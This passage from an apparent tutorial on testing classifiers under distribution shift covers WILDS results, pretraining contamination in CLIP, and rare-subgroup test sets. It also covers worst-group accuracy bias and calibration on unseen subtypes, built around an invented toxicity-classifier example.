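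A larger test set doesn't solve this problem, because luck is only part of it. For example, 20 versions of the toxicity classifier might all reach about 92% accuracy on their own site but range from 80% to 87% on the other one (invented figures). If the developers choose the 87% version, it may well be 87% accurate on that site, but on a third site another version may be the best and theirs no better than average. The 87% figure applies to a site where the developers had labels for choosing the model, but they wanted to know the accuracy on sites where they have none.

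Choosing a version of the classifier on unfamiliar data requires an OOD validation set from a third site. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In DomainBed, pooled validation did better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, by 3.2 points for ordinary training, but most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averages only 0.8 points. Koh and colleagues found that choosing on an OOD validation set rather than an in-domain one improved OOD performance on three of six WILDS datasets and made no difference on the other three. They suggest that the results might differ from DomainBed's because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, which are more similar to one another than cartoons and photographs are.

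The largest improvement was on Camelyon17, where accuracy at the fifth hospital rose from 65.8% to 70.3%. Given the variation between seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the improvement could be partly chance. In-domain accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. The drop from familiar to new hospitals was therefore 33 points with one validation set and 23 with the other, for the same network and the same test patches. Developers who report such a drop should also report how they chose the model.

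With only two sites, it seems best to choose the model on in-domain data and keep the second site for the test.

### Telling shift from difficulty

Accuracy can also fall on a new domain because its examples are harder for any classifier. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Where wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, so even a detector trained in those regions would be less accurate there.

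WILDS separates the two explanations by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. The ideal comparison would train a second classifier entirely on the new domain and test both classifiers on the same examples from that domain. To be fair, it would need as much labelled data from the new domain as the original training set contained, and none of the WILDS datasets had that much. WILDS therefore added some data from the new domain to the training set, usually replacing old data so that the total stayed about the same.

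For Camelyon17, WILDS moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% without the extra slide in training. The table shows both this controlled comparison and the usual one for three datasets. FMoW accuracies are for the worst region. The RxRx1 task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received.

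| Dataset and shift | Usual drop: familiar data to new domain | Controlled drop: same test data, with and without the new domain in training |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 22.9 points (93.2% to 70.3%) | 11.9 points (82.9% to 71.0%) |
| FMoW, later years | 24.6 points (57.4% to 32.8%) | 16.3 points (48.6% to 32.3%) |
| RxRx1, new laboratory batches | 6.0 points (35.9% to 29.9%) | 9.9 points (39.8% to 29.9%) |

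For Camelyon17 and FMoW, the usual comparison gives a larger drop than the controlled one. Harder examples probably account for only part of the difference, because the controlled drop is likely to be an underestimate. A classifier can't learn everything about a hospital from one slide, and a classifier trained on a mixture has to fit the old domains as well. On RxRx1, the usual comparison understates the effect of the shift. Its in-domain test set has a slightly larger share of a rare cell type on which the classifier does badly, and this lowers in-domain accuracy.

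This control only works if a single classifier can learn both domains. Koh and colleagues could not train a model that did well on all the cell types in a dataset about where proteins bind to DNA, even when all of them were in the training data. This was part of the reason they left the dataset out of the benchmark.

To run the same check, the developers of the toxicity classifier could label 10,000 more comments from the other site, by authors who don't appear in the test set, and replace 10,000 of the old training comments with them. If accuracy on the 4,000 test comments rose from 84% to 90% (an invented result), the shift would account for at least 6 of the 8 points lost. If it stayed at 84%, the other site's comments might be harder to judge, perhaps because more of them are sarcastic.

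Hard comments explain low accuracy but not overconfidence. Suppose the retrained classifier is still 84% accurate, but its mean confidence has fallen from 91% to 85%. Retraining has then cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 7 points to 1 without improving accuracy. The shift would therefore have caused almost all of the original gap, but not the loss of accuracy.

### Shifts that did little damage

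Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. The benchmark therefore can't show how often real shifts cause such drops, and the datasets they rejected are informative about this.

On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, models that named the kinds of object in each image showed no substantial drop in performance across users, weather, time or location. Earlier studies of the same dataset found that such shifts do hurt performance at locating and outlining objects, so the result depends on the task as well as the shift. Further tests covered new product categories and later years for Amazon product reviews, and new users and later years for Yelp reviews. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops.

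Koh and colleagues also examined records of New York police stops, in which a simple classifier predicted whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, but only 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. Distribution shift didn't cause this disparity. More than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people, and training only on stops of Black pedestrians, with the same number of examples, still gave 13.1% for Black pedestrians. They suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

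These results concern accuracy and similar measures. A shift that barely changes accuracy could still change a classifier's confidence, so developers should measure calibration even then.

### Domains that pretraining has already covered

Developers need to know what a classifier was trained on before they can call a domain unseen. Many now start from a network that another organisation trained on vast amounts of web data, which may include the test domain.

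Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, studied this for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP does far better on sketches, paintings and clip art than classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, and many researchers had taken this as evidence that it generalises to new domains. Its training data could have helped in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data include copies or near-copies of test images. In domain contamination, they include other images of the same kind, such as different sketches.

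*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that CLIP's accuracy was strongly correlated with how closely test images resembled their nearest neighbours in the training data. Yet CLIP still did well after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later examined that reduced training set and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were drawings, paintings and other renditions.

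They then filtered the whole domain of renditions out of the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used them to build and check classifiers that sort images by style. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. They trained one CLIP model from scratch on the resulting 57 million images and, for comparison, another on 57 million random images from the same web collection. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

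The two models had similar accuracy on natural test images, 39.7% for the model trained only on natural images and 37.0% for the other. On renditions, the first model reached 17.8% and the second 39.6%. The ratio between the two stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

The strict filter removed ambiguous images, such as collages, as well as renditions, so the loss of ambiguous images might have caused the difference. But when the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions and added no ambiguous ones, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, which shows that adding renditions was enough to raise it. The experiment covers only one pair of domains and measures accuracy, not calibration, so it doesn't show how much pretraining exposure makes calibration look better than it is.

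Possible overlap between pretraining data and an out-of-distribution test set affects how to interpret some calibration results. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. One of their eight tasks moves from photographs to other types of image, which CLIP, one of their pretrained models, may already have been trained on. That exposure may partly explain the better calibration on this task, but it seems less likely to explain the results for their shifts between mammography scanners.

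Developers who know what data a model was pretrained on can keep those data out of the test set. For the code-completion dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues used a model pretrained on a public collection of code and put every repository in that collection in the training split. For Camelyon17, they keep two leaderboards, one of which accepts only models trained from scratch.

The toxicity classifier would probably start from a language model whose pretraining data the developers can't inspect, and those data may include the other site's public comments. Testing on comments posted after the pretraining data were collected would rule out direct copies, but the model may still have been trained on the site's style and vocabulary. This overlap matters little if the developers plan to use the classifier on other public websites, because the language model was probably trained on text from those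 sites too. If they plan to sell it to companies for private staff forums, they need test comments from a private forum.

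## Building test sets for rare and unseen subpopulations

The toxicity classifier is 92% accurate on its own site but 78% accurate on the 300 comments that mention a small religious group. The developers found this gap because they happened to check that group. To test the tail systematically, they have to decide which groups to check and collect enough examples of each. They also need a way to find groups they didn't think of.

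### Defining the groups

The simplest way to define a subpopulation is by one attribute of the input, such as the region a satellite image comes from or the religion a comment mentions. Accuracy on such a group doesn't show which kind of error the classifier makes. Suppose 60 of the 300 comments are toxic (an invented figure). At 78% accuracy, the classifier makes 66 errors. If it flags 60 harmless comments and misses 6 toxic ones, it flags a quarter of the harmless comments. If it flags 18 harmless comments and misses 48 toxic ones, it misses 80% of the toxic ones.

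Crossing the attribute with the label separates these two cases. Koh and colleagues do this for CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of comments on online articles. They record which of eight identities a comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and split each identity into toxic and non-toxic comments, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap, because one comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group. A small language model trained in the ordinary way classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. A similar model was right on 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians, but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people.

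These groups depend on what a comment mentions rather than who wrote it. A classifier might accurately classify comments about a religious group and still misclassify comments written in its members' dialect. Testing for this requires information about who wrote each comment, which a site with anonymous comments doesn't have.

Calibration tests need groups defined by attribute alone, like the hospitals in an example from *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021). Groups that are also split by label don't work, because in a group that contains only harmless comments, every "toxic" prediction is wrong, whatever its confidence.

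Waterbirds, an artificial image dataset, also crosses an attribute (background) with a label (type of bird). Each image shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a background from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

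### Accuracy by region on satellite images

In the FMoW results, the average accuracy conceals much lower accuracy in one region. On images from 2016 onwards, Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The average over all images was about 53%. Accuracy in the other regions was between 55% and 59%, so roughly an eighth of the test images must have come from Africa. If accuracy there fell by another ten points, the average would fall by little more than one point.

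A small share of the training data is a reason to test a group, but it doesn't predict how accurate the classifier will be on that group. Africa and Oceania both have far fewer training images than the other regions, yet accuracy on the later images was highest in Oceania, at 59.1%, and Africa had done well on images from before 2013, at 69.1%. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with more data, whereas Africa may be more distinct and may have changed more over the period. Africa's mix of land uses also differs, with far fewer recreational facilities and more single residential units.

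### Natural proportions or oversampling

A test set in natural proportions gives the right overall accuracy but contains few examples of rare groups. The alternative is to collect extra examples of those groups and correct the overall average afterwards.

The Waterbirds test set oversamples the rare groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains that these groups would otherwise have had too few images for an accurate estimate, and that oversampling was possible only because the researchers generated the images themselves. The image counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the accuracies are invented.

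| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 85% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 95% |

The plain average over the 5,794 test images is 89.9%. To recover the accuracy in the training mix, multiply each group's accuracy a_g by its share of the training data q_g and add the results:

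natural accuracy = Σ_g q_g · a_g = 97.2%

In natural proportions, a test set of this size would have only about 68 images of waterbirds on land, and the standard error of accuracy on them would be 5.6 points. With 642 images, it is 1.8 points. The reweighted average accuracy is only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.25 points compared with 0.22 for a natural test set of the same size.

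The developers of the toxicity classifier could label 1,200 more comments that mention the religious group, by authors who don't appear in the training data. If accuracy on the group stayed at 78%, the plain average over all 11,200 comments would fall to 90.5%. Weighting the group at its natural share of 3% would bring the average back to 92.0%. The developers would have to label about 50,000 randomly sampled comments to get 1,500 that mention the group.

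Reweighting corrects the proportions of the groups, but it doesn't correct a biased sample within a group. If the developers find the extra comments by searching for the group's official name, they will miss comments that use a slur instead, and the classifier may handle those differently.

### Sampling error and the lowest score

For accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 78% on 300 comments has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 300), or 2.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 73% to 83%. That is precise enough to show that the classifier does worse on this group than on the rest of the site, but not to tell whether a new version that scores 81% is better. With 1,500 comments, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. If a few authors wrote many of the comments, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

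To keep these errors small in CivilComments, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set, left out an identity with too little data, and merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities into "other religions". Every identity then had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. The merger makes the estimate more precise, but a classifier that fails only on comments about Hindus might still look acceptable.

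Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on each of 16 groups, and the developers test it on 100 comments from each (invented figures). Each result has a standard error of 3.6 points. The lowest of 16 independent, normally distributed results lies on average 1.77 standard errors below their common mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is:

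85 − 1.77 × 3.57 = 78.7%

The developers would see the lowest-scoring group six points below the average even though no group is worse than any other. With 1,000 comments per group, the expected lowest score is 83.0%. The bias is always downwards, and it grows with more groups or fewer examples per group. It is small when one group really is much worse than the rest, because that group then has the lowest score in almost every sample.

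To check for this bias, the developers can simulate the test with every group at the same accuracy and see how often the lowest score is at least as low as the one they observed. They can also find the worst group on half of the test data and report its accuracy on the other half. That accuracy is an unbiased estimate for the group they picked, but they may have picked the wrong group by chance, in which case the true worst-group accuracy is lower.

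Retraining also adds variation. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across five training runs that differed only in random seed.

Small groups also make it hard to compare training methods. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no method that consistently beat ordinary training across patient subpopulations, but its estimates were imprecise and it may have been too small to detect some differences. It also notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups.

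### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Much research on subpopulations has treated worst-group accuracy as the main measure of success. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. Without group labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy mainly when the training data contained a misleading correlation, as in Waterbirds, or when one class was much rarer than another. They helped little when an attribute was rare but not tied to the label, and not at all when the attribute was absent from training.

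Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and the two classes are the groups. One classifier catches 60 toxic comments and flags 20 harmless ones. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and its precision for the toxic class is 75%. A second classifier catches 85 toxic comments but flags 100 harmless ones, which raises worst-group accuracy to 85% and lowers precision for the toxic class to 46%. Developers who reported only worst-group accuracy would prefer the second classifier despite its lower precision.

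The study is also useful to developers who have group labels for the test set but not for model selection. On six of the datasets, choosing the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best available version. Choosing by overall accuracy gave an average gap of 15.0 points.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of bird species within the minority groups of Waterbirds changed. Similarly, if most of the 300 comments were about a festival and next month's are about a court case, the 78% may no longer apply.

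### Unseen subtypes: BREEDS

Some subpopulations never appear in the training data, even though their label does. A classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and later have to classify a dalmatian. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds tests of this kind from existing ImageNet photographs. It merges ImageNet's narrow classes into broader superclasses and randomly divides the subclasses of each superclass into two sets. The classifier learns to predict the superclass from one set, and is then tested on held-out photographs of those subclasses and on photographs of the unseen ones.

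ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues rearranged this hierarchy by hand so that members of a superclass look alike and superclasses at the same level are about equally broad. They used it to make four tasks, ranging from 13 superclasses with 20 subclasses each to 17 superclasses of living things with four subclasses each.

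They also checked whether people could recognise the unseen subclasses as members of the superclass. They showed human annotators two unnamed groups of photographs, each containing familiar subclasses of one superclass, and asked them to assign each new photograph to a group. Because the groups had no names, annotators could not simply rely on knowing that a dalmatian is a dog. They were only slightly less accurate on unseen subclasses than on familiar ones, and the difference was within the margin of error on two of the four tasks.

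Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. They had to choose among all the superclasses, which is harder than the annotators' choice between two. With the same two-way choice, the best network did better than the annotators on familiar subclasses but worse than the annotators did on unseen ones.

Retraining only the network's last layer on the unseen subclasses recovered part of the lost performance. A network trained entirely on those subclasses did even better, so the photographs were not too hard to classify.

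The developers of the toxicity classifier could build a similar test from subtypes of abuse, such as the threats, insults and obscenity marked in the CivilComments annotations. If the developers' own data had such annotations, they could remove all threats from the training, model-selection and calibration data and put them in the test set. The test set would also need harmless comments, because threats alone show only how many toxic comments the classifier catches. To follow BREEDS fully, the harmless comments should come from topics also held out of training.

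### Groups that nobody labelled

Someone has to name the groups before any of these tests can be run. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what they call hidden stratification, where a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a classifier does much worse.

A clear example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.87 on the class as a whole, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones and most need a correct diagnosis.

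Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subsets. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. Using these labels on hip X-rays, they found that a classifier that detected 98.1% of all fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the standard error of the 90.0% figure is almost 5 percentage points. The method can't reveal a subclass that the experts leave out.

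In error auditing, a reviewer looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem this way, after noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Auditing takes less labelling, but the reviewer has to recognise the pattern and may never see a very rare subset.

The third way is an automatic search, now often called slice discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which groups nearby points, to divide the network's internal features for all test examples of one class into two to five clusters. They then compared clusters with high and low error rates. On the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. The method separated the known subclasses poorly on X-rays of bones and joints, where, for example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

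Slice discovery can find only differences that the network's features preserve. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls this a paradox because training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so clustering their features may miss a slice defined by that variation. Recorded attributes are not a complete substitute because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata available to developers.

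A slice chosen for its high error rate will also look worse than it is, for the same reason that the lowest of 16 group scores does. The developers should therefore describe the slice in words, collect new examples that fit the description, and measure accuracy on those.

### Worst-case loss over all large subpopulations

Developers can also set a minimum group size and ask how badly the classifier could do on any group at least that large. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this using a set of attributes Z, such as a comment's topic and length. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss, for example the error rate, among inputs with attributes Z. A distribution Q counts as a subpopulation if the whole population P is a mixture of Q and some remainder Q′, with a weight a of at least α on Q:

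P = a · Q + (1 − a) · Q′, with a ≥ α

The worst-case loss is the highest expected loss over all such Q:

W_α = sup_Q E_{Z∼Q}[μ(Z)]

There are infinitely many possible subpopulations, but the solution is simple: rank inputs by μ(Z), take the worst fraction α, and average. In symbols:

W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt

Here q(1 − t) is the value of μ(Z) that a share 1 − t of the population does not exceed.

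Suppose Z is the topic of a comment. On the classifier's own site, the 3% of comments that mention the religious group have an error rate of 22%. Let another 12% be about politics, with an error rate of 14%, and the remaining 85% have an error rate of 6.7% (invented figures, which together give the familiar 8%). For α = 10%, the worst subpopulation contains all the comments about the religious group and enough political ones to make up the other 7%:

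W_0.10 = (3 × 22% + 7 × 14%) / 10 = 16.4%

If the developers don't know which α to choose, they can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α that satisfies it. Li and colleagues call this value α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness, with lower values being better. With a limit of 15% errors, α* is about 16%, so every mixture of these topics that makes up at least that share of the site's comments stays within the limit.

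The result depends heavily on Z. If Z identified each comment and its label, the worst 10% of the 10,000 comments would include all 800 errors, and the worst-case error rate would be 80%. Any classifier that is 92% accurate would get the same figure, so the measure would be useless for comparing them. With too few attributes, the measure can miss a group on which the classifier performs poorly. In a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, considering age and race together revealed differences that neither attribute revealed alone.

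The developers don't know μ(Z), because each test comment shows only whether one prediction was right. Li and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss in two stages. They first train a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from Z. They then average the highest predicted losses on the rest of the data and correct for the second model's errors in that worst fraction. Finally, they swap the parts and average the results, so that every example is used in both stages.

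Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) earlier used the same kind of worst case as a training objective in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. Using it only for evaluation is easier and works with a classifier someone else has trained.

The method can't test subpopulations that are absent from the data, because every Q is a part of P. Small samples also remain a problem. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove contain a factor of 1/α, so they are ten times looser for subpopulations of 3% than for those of 30%.

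## Why accuracy alone misleads under shift

The toxicity team has labelled test sets for its own site, another site and the rare groups, and could report just the accuracy on each. Suppose the team must choose between two classifiers, A and B, and both are right on 84% of the 4,000 comments from the other site. The moderation software acts on a prediction only if the classifier's confidence is above 95%, and sends every other comment to a human. All figures for A and B are invented.

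| Classifier | Accuracy | Comments acted on | Wrong among these | Comments sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2,400 | 240 (10%) | 1,600 |
| B | 84% | 1,200 | 48 (4%) | 2,800 |

Both classifiers make 640 errors in total, so they have the same accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated, fewer than 5% of the predictions it makes with confidence above 95% should be wrong. This is true of B, but A makes more than twice as many errors on these predictions as its confidence implies.

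A saves moderators from reading 1,200 more comments than B does but makes 192 more mistakes, or one for every 6.25 comments saved. At this threshold, B is the better choice for sites where avoiding one mistake matters more than saving moderators from reading about six comments. A's only fault may be that all its confidences are too high, in which case a higher threshold would give the same results as B. To find out, the developers need to count errors at several thresholds.

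Real classifiers, too, can have equal accuracy but different calibration. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 networks before and after temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at 96.2% on clean images and 69.8% on corrupted ones. ECE fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points on clean images and from 14.8 to 10.7 points on corrupted ones.

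### Using an old threshold on new data

Developers often choose a threshold on in-domain data to limit the false-positive rate, which here is the share of harmless comments that the software deletes. Suppose the software deletes comments with a toxicity probability above 90%, because at this threshold it deletes only 1% of the harmless comments on the original site. The table shows the results of using the same threshold on the other site, and on the original site after most of the trolls have left. The 92% and 84% accuracies and the sizes of the two test sets come from the running example, and the other figures are invented for this table.

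| | Own site | Another site | Own site, fewer trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless / toxic comments | 8,000 / 2,000 | 3,200 / 800 | 9,500 / 500 |
| Harmless comments deleted | 80 | 128 | 95 |
| Toxic comments deleted | 1,000 | 400 | 250 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of deletions that are wrong | 7% | 24% | 28% |
| Accuracy with a 50% threshold | 92% | 84% | 95% |

On the other site, the software deletes four times the intended share of harmless comments. The developers couldn't have worked this out from the drop in accuracy, because missed toxic comments alone could have caused the same drop.

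The last column is a case of label shift. Harmless comments look the same as before, so the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Accuracy rises because the classifier is wrong less often on harmless comments than on toxic ones, and harmless comments now make up a larger share of the total. A team that monitored only accuracy would think the classifier had improved, but a deleted comment is almost four times as likely to be harmless as before.

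### Overconfidence on unseen subtypes

The amount of overconfidence in these examples is invented. In August 2026, Su and colleagues measured how much confidence falls when a classifier loses accuracy on unseen subtypes. Their classifiers had to recognise broad categories, such as "bear" or "fungus", in new photographs of both familiar and unseen subtypes.

The five network architectures tested were AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T. The largest test, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are tasks from BREEDS, and iNat-25 uses species from 25 biological orders. The results below are for ResNet-50, with familiar subtypes before the arrow and unseen ones after it.

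| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy on all four datasets. The other networks behaved similarly, as did two small networks on low-resolution images from CIFAR-100. ECE rose by 5 to 28 points in all 22 combinations of dataset and network.

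The averages hide large differences between categories. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 was trained on 117 subtypes of dog, and its accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. For big cats, where it was trained on just three subtypes, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, and ECE on unseen subtypes was 81 points. Nobody could have predicted this difference from in-domain accuracy, which was similar for the two categories. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of training images fixed. ECE then rose by 23 points on unseen subtypes, instead of 31, which suggests that more varied training data helps even when there isn't more of it.

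Su and colleagues also tested whether any shift that reduces accuracy this much would cause as much overconfidence. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs of familiar subtypes and, for each corruption, estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. On average over the four datasets, accuracy fell by about 28 points in both cases, but confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. Overconfidence therefore grew by about 11 points under corruption and 19 points on unseen subtypes. Developers who test only on blurred and noisy images could underestimate how overconfident their classifier will be on new subtypes, even if they estimate the drop in accuracy correctly.

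Temperature scaling did not fix the miscalibration on unseen subtypes. On ImageNet-25, a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes removed less than a fifth of the ECE on unseen ones. On iNat-25, it lowered that ECE from 19.3 to 8.3 points, still well above the 1.4 points on familiar subtypes after scaling. Fitting the temperature on the unseen subtypes instead brought their ECE down to between 2 and 5 points, but raised ECE on the familiar ones to about 10. No single temperature suits both, and a system that switched between two would have to recognise which photographs show unseen subtypes.

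Standard methods were poor at distinguishing unseen subtypes from familiar ones. Given one random photograph of each from ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 is less confident on the unseen subtype about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On iNat-25 the figure is 56%. A score based on distance from the known categories in the network's internal features did slightly worse than guessing on every dataset. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad categories places all subtypes of a category close together, including new ones.

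This also limits how many errors a confidence threshold can catch. On the three ImageNet-based datasets, a threshold that flags the least confident 5% of familiar photographs flagged only 12% to 16% of unseen ones, while ResNet-50 misclassified at least 39% of the unseen ones. Even if every flagged photograph were an error, at least 23% of the unseen photographs would be unflagged errors.

All of these networks started from random weights, whereas many developers today start from a pretrained network. Su and colleagues tested pretraining on ImageNet-25 with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's thousand narrow classes. The rise in ECE on unseen subtypes shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and the contrast with corruption almost disappeared. Without pretraining, confidence fell by 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes and by 0.76 points under corruption. With pretraining,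 the figures were 0.52 and 0.56. The contrast may therefore be weak in many current systems, although the pretrained network was still badly overconfident.

The study covers only images, and each reported figure comes from one training run, though a second run gave similar gaps. A text classifier may be overconfident by a different amount, for example on a new kind of insult.

### Accuracy on the line

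Some evidence also suggests that separate tests on shifted data add little. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, on pairs of in-domain and OOD test sets. For many pairs, a model's in-domain accuracy closely predicted its OOD accuracy.

They first converted each accuracy to a probit. The probit of 84%, for example, is 0.99, because 84% of a normal distribution lies less than 0.99 standard deviations above its mean. This stretches the scale near 100%, where an improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. On the new scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

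probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · probit(in-domain accuracy) + b

R², the share of variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) results explained by a line fitted against in-domain results, was 0.996 for a repeated collection of ImageNet and 0.984 for FMoW's later satellite images. Changing network size, training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not away from it.

Suppose the toxicity classifier follows such a line with a slope of 1. Its accuracies of 92% on the original site and 84% on the other have probits of 1.41 and 0.99, so the intercept b is about −0.41. A new version with 95% accuracy on the original site has a probit of 1.64 there, which gives a probit of 1.23 on the other site, or 89% accuracy. If developers trusted the line, they could choose between versions using in-domain data alone.

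They would still need labelled comments from the other site to find the line, and each new site could have a different line. The formula also doesn't use confidences, so it can't distinguish A from B.

### When the trend fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own finding. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

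Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy can even be negatively correlated. They took the ten Camelyon17 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The in-domain differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers with a penalty that discouraged them from relying on the same features as each other. The resulting accuracies covered a wider range, and the negative correlation was much clearer.

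Earlier studies could easily have missed this negative relation. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on the same plot. A study that keeps only the version with the best in-domain accuracy can also miss it, because it may discard the versions that do best on new data.

A misleading feature can produce such a reversal. Suppose trolls on the original site often attack the small religious group, so its name is a useful sign of toxicity there. On a site run by members of the group, the name appears mostly in harmless comments. Versions that rely more on the name will do better on the original site and worse on the other. Teney and colleagues found negative relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading feature. They concede that it's hard to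 estimate how common such cases are.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels can make out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy more likely to fall as in-domain accuracy rises. On a version of Colored MNIST, the two rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the relation became negative when more were wrong. It stayed positive if training stopped before the models memorised the wrong labels. Annotators often disagree about toxicity, so label noise is a realistic concern for comment moderation.

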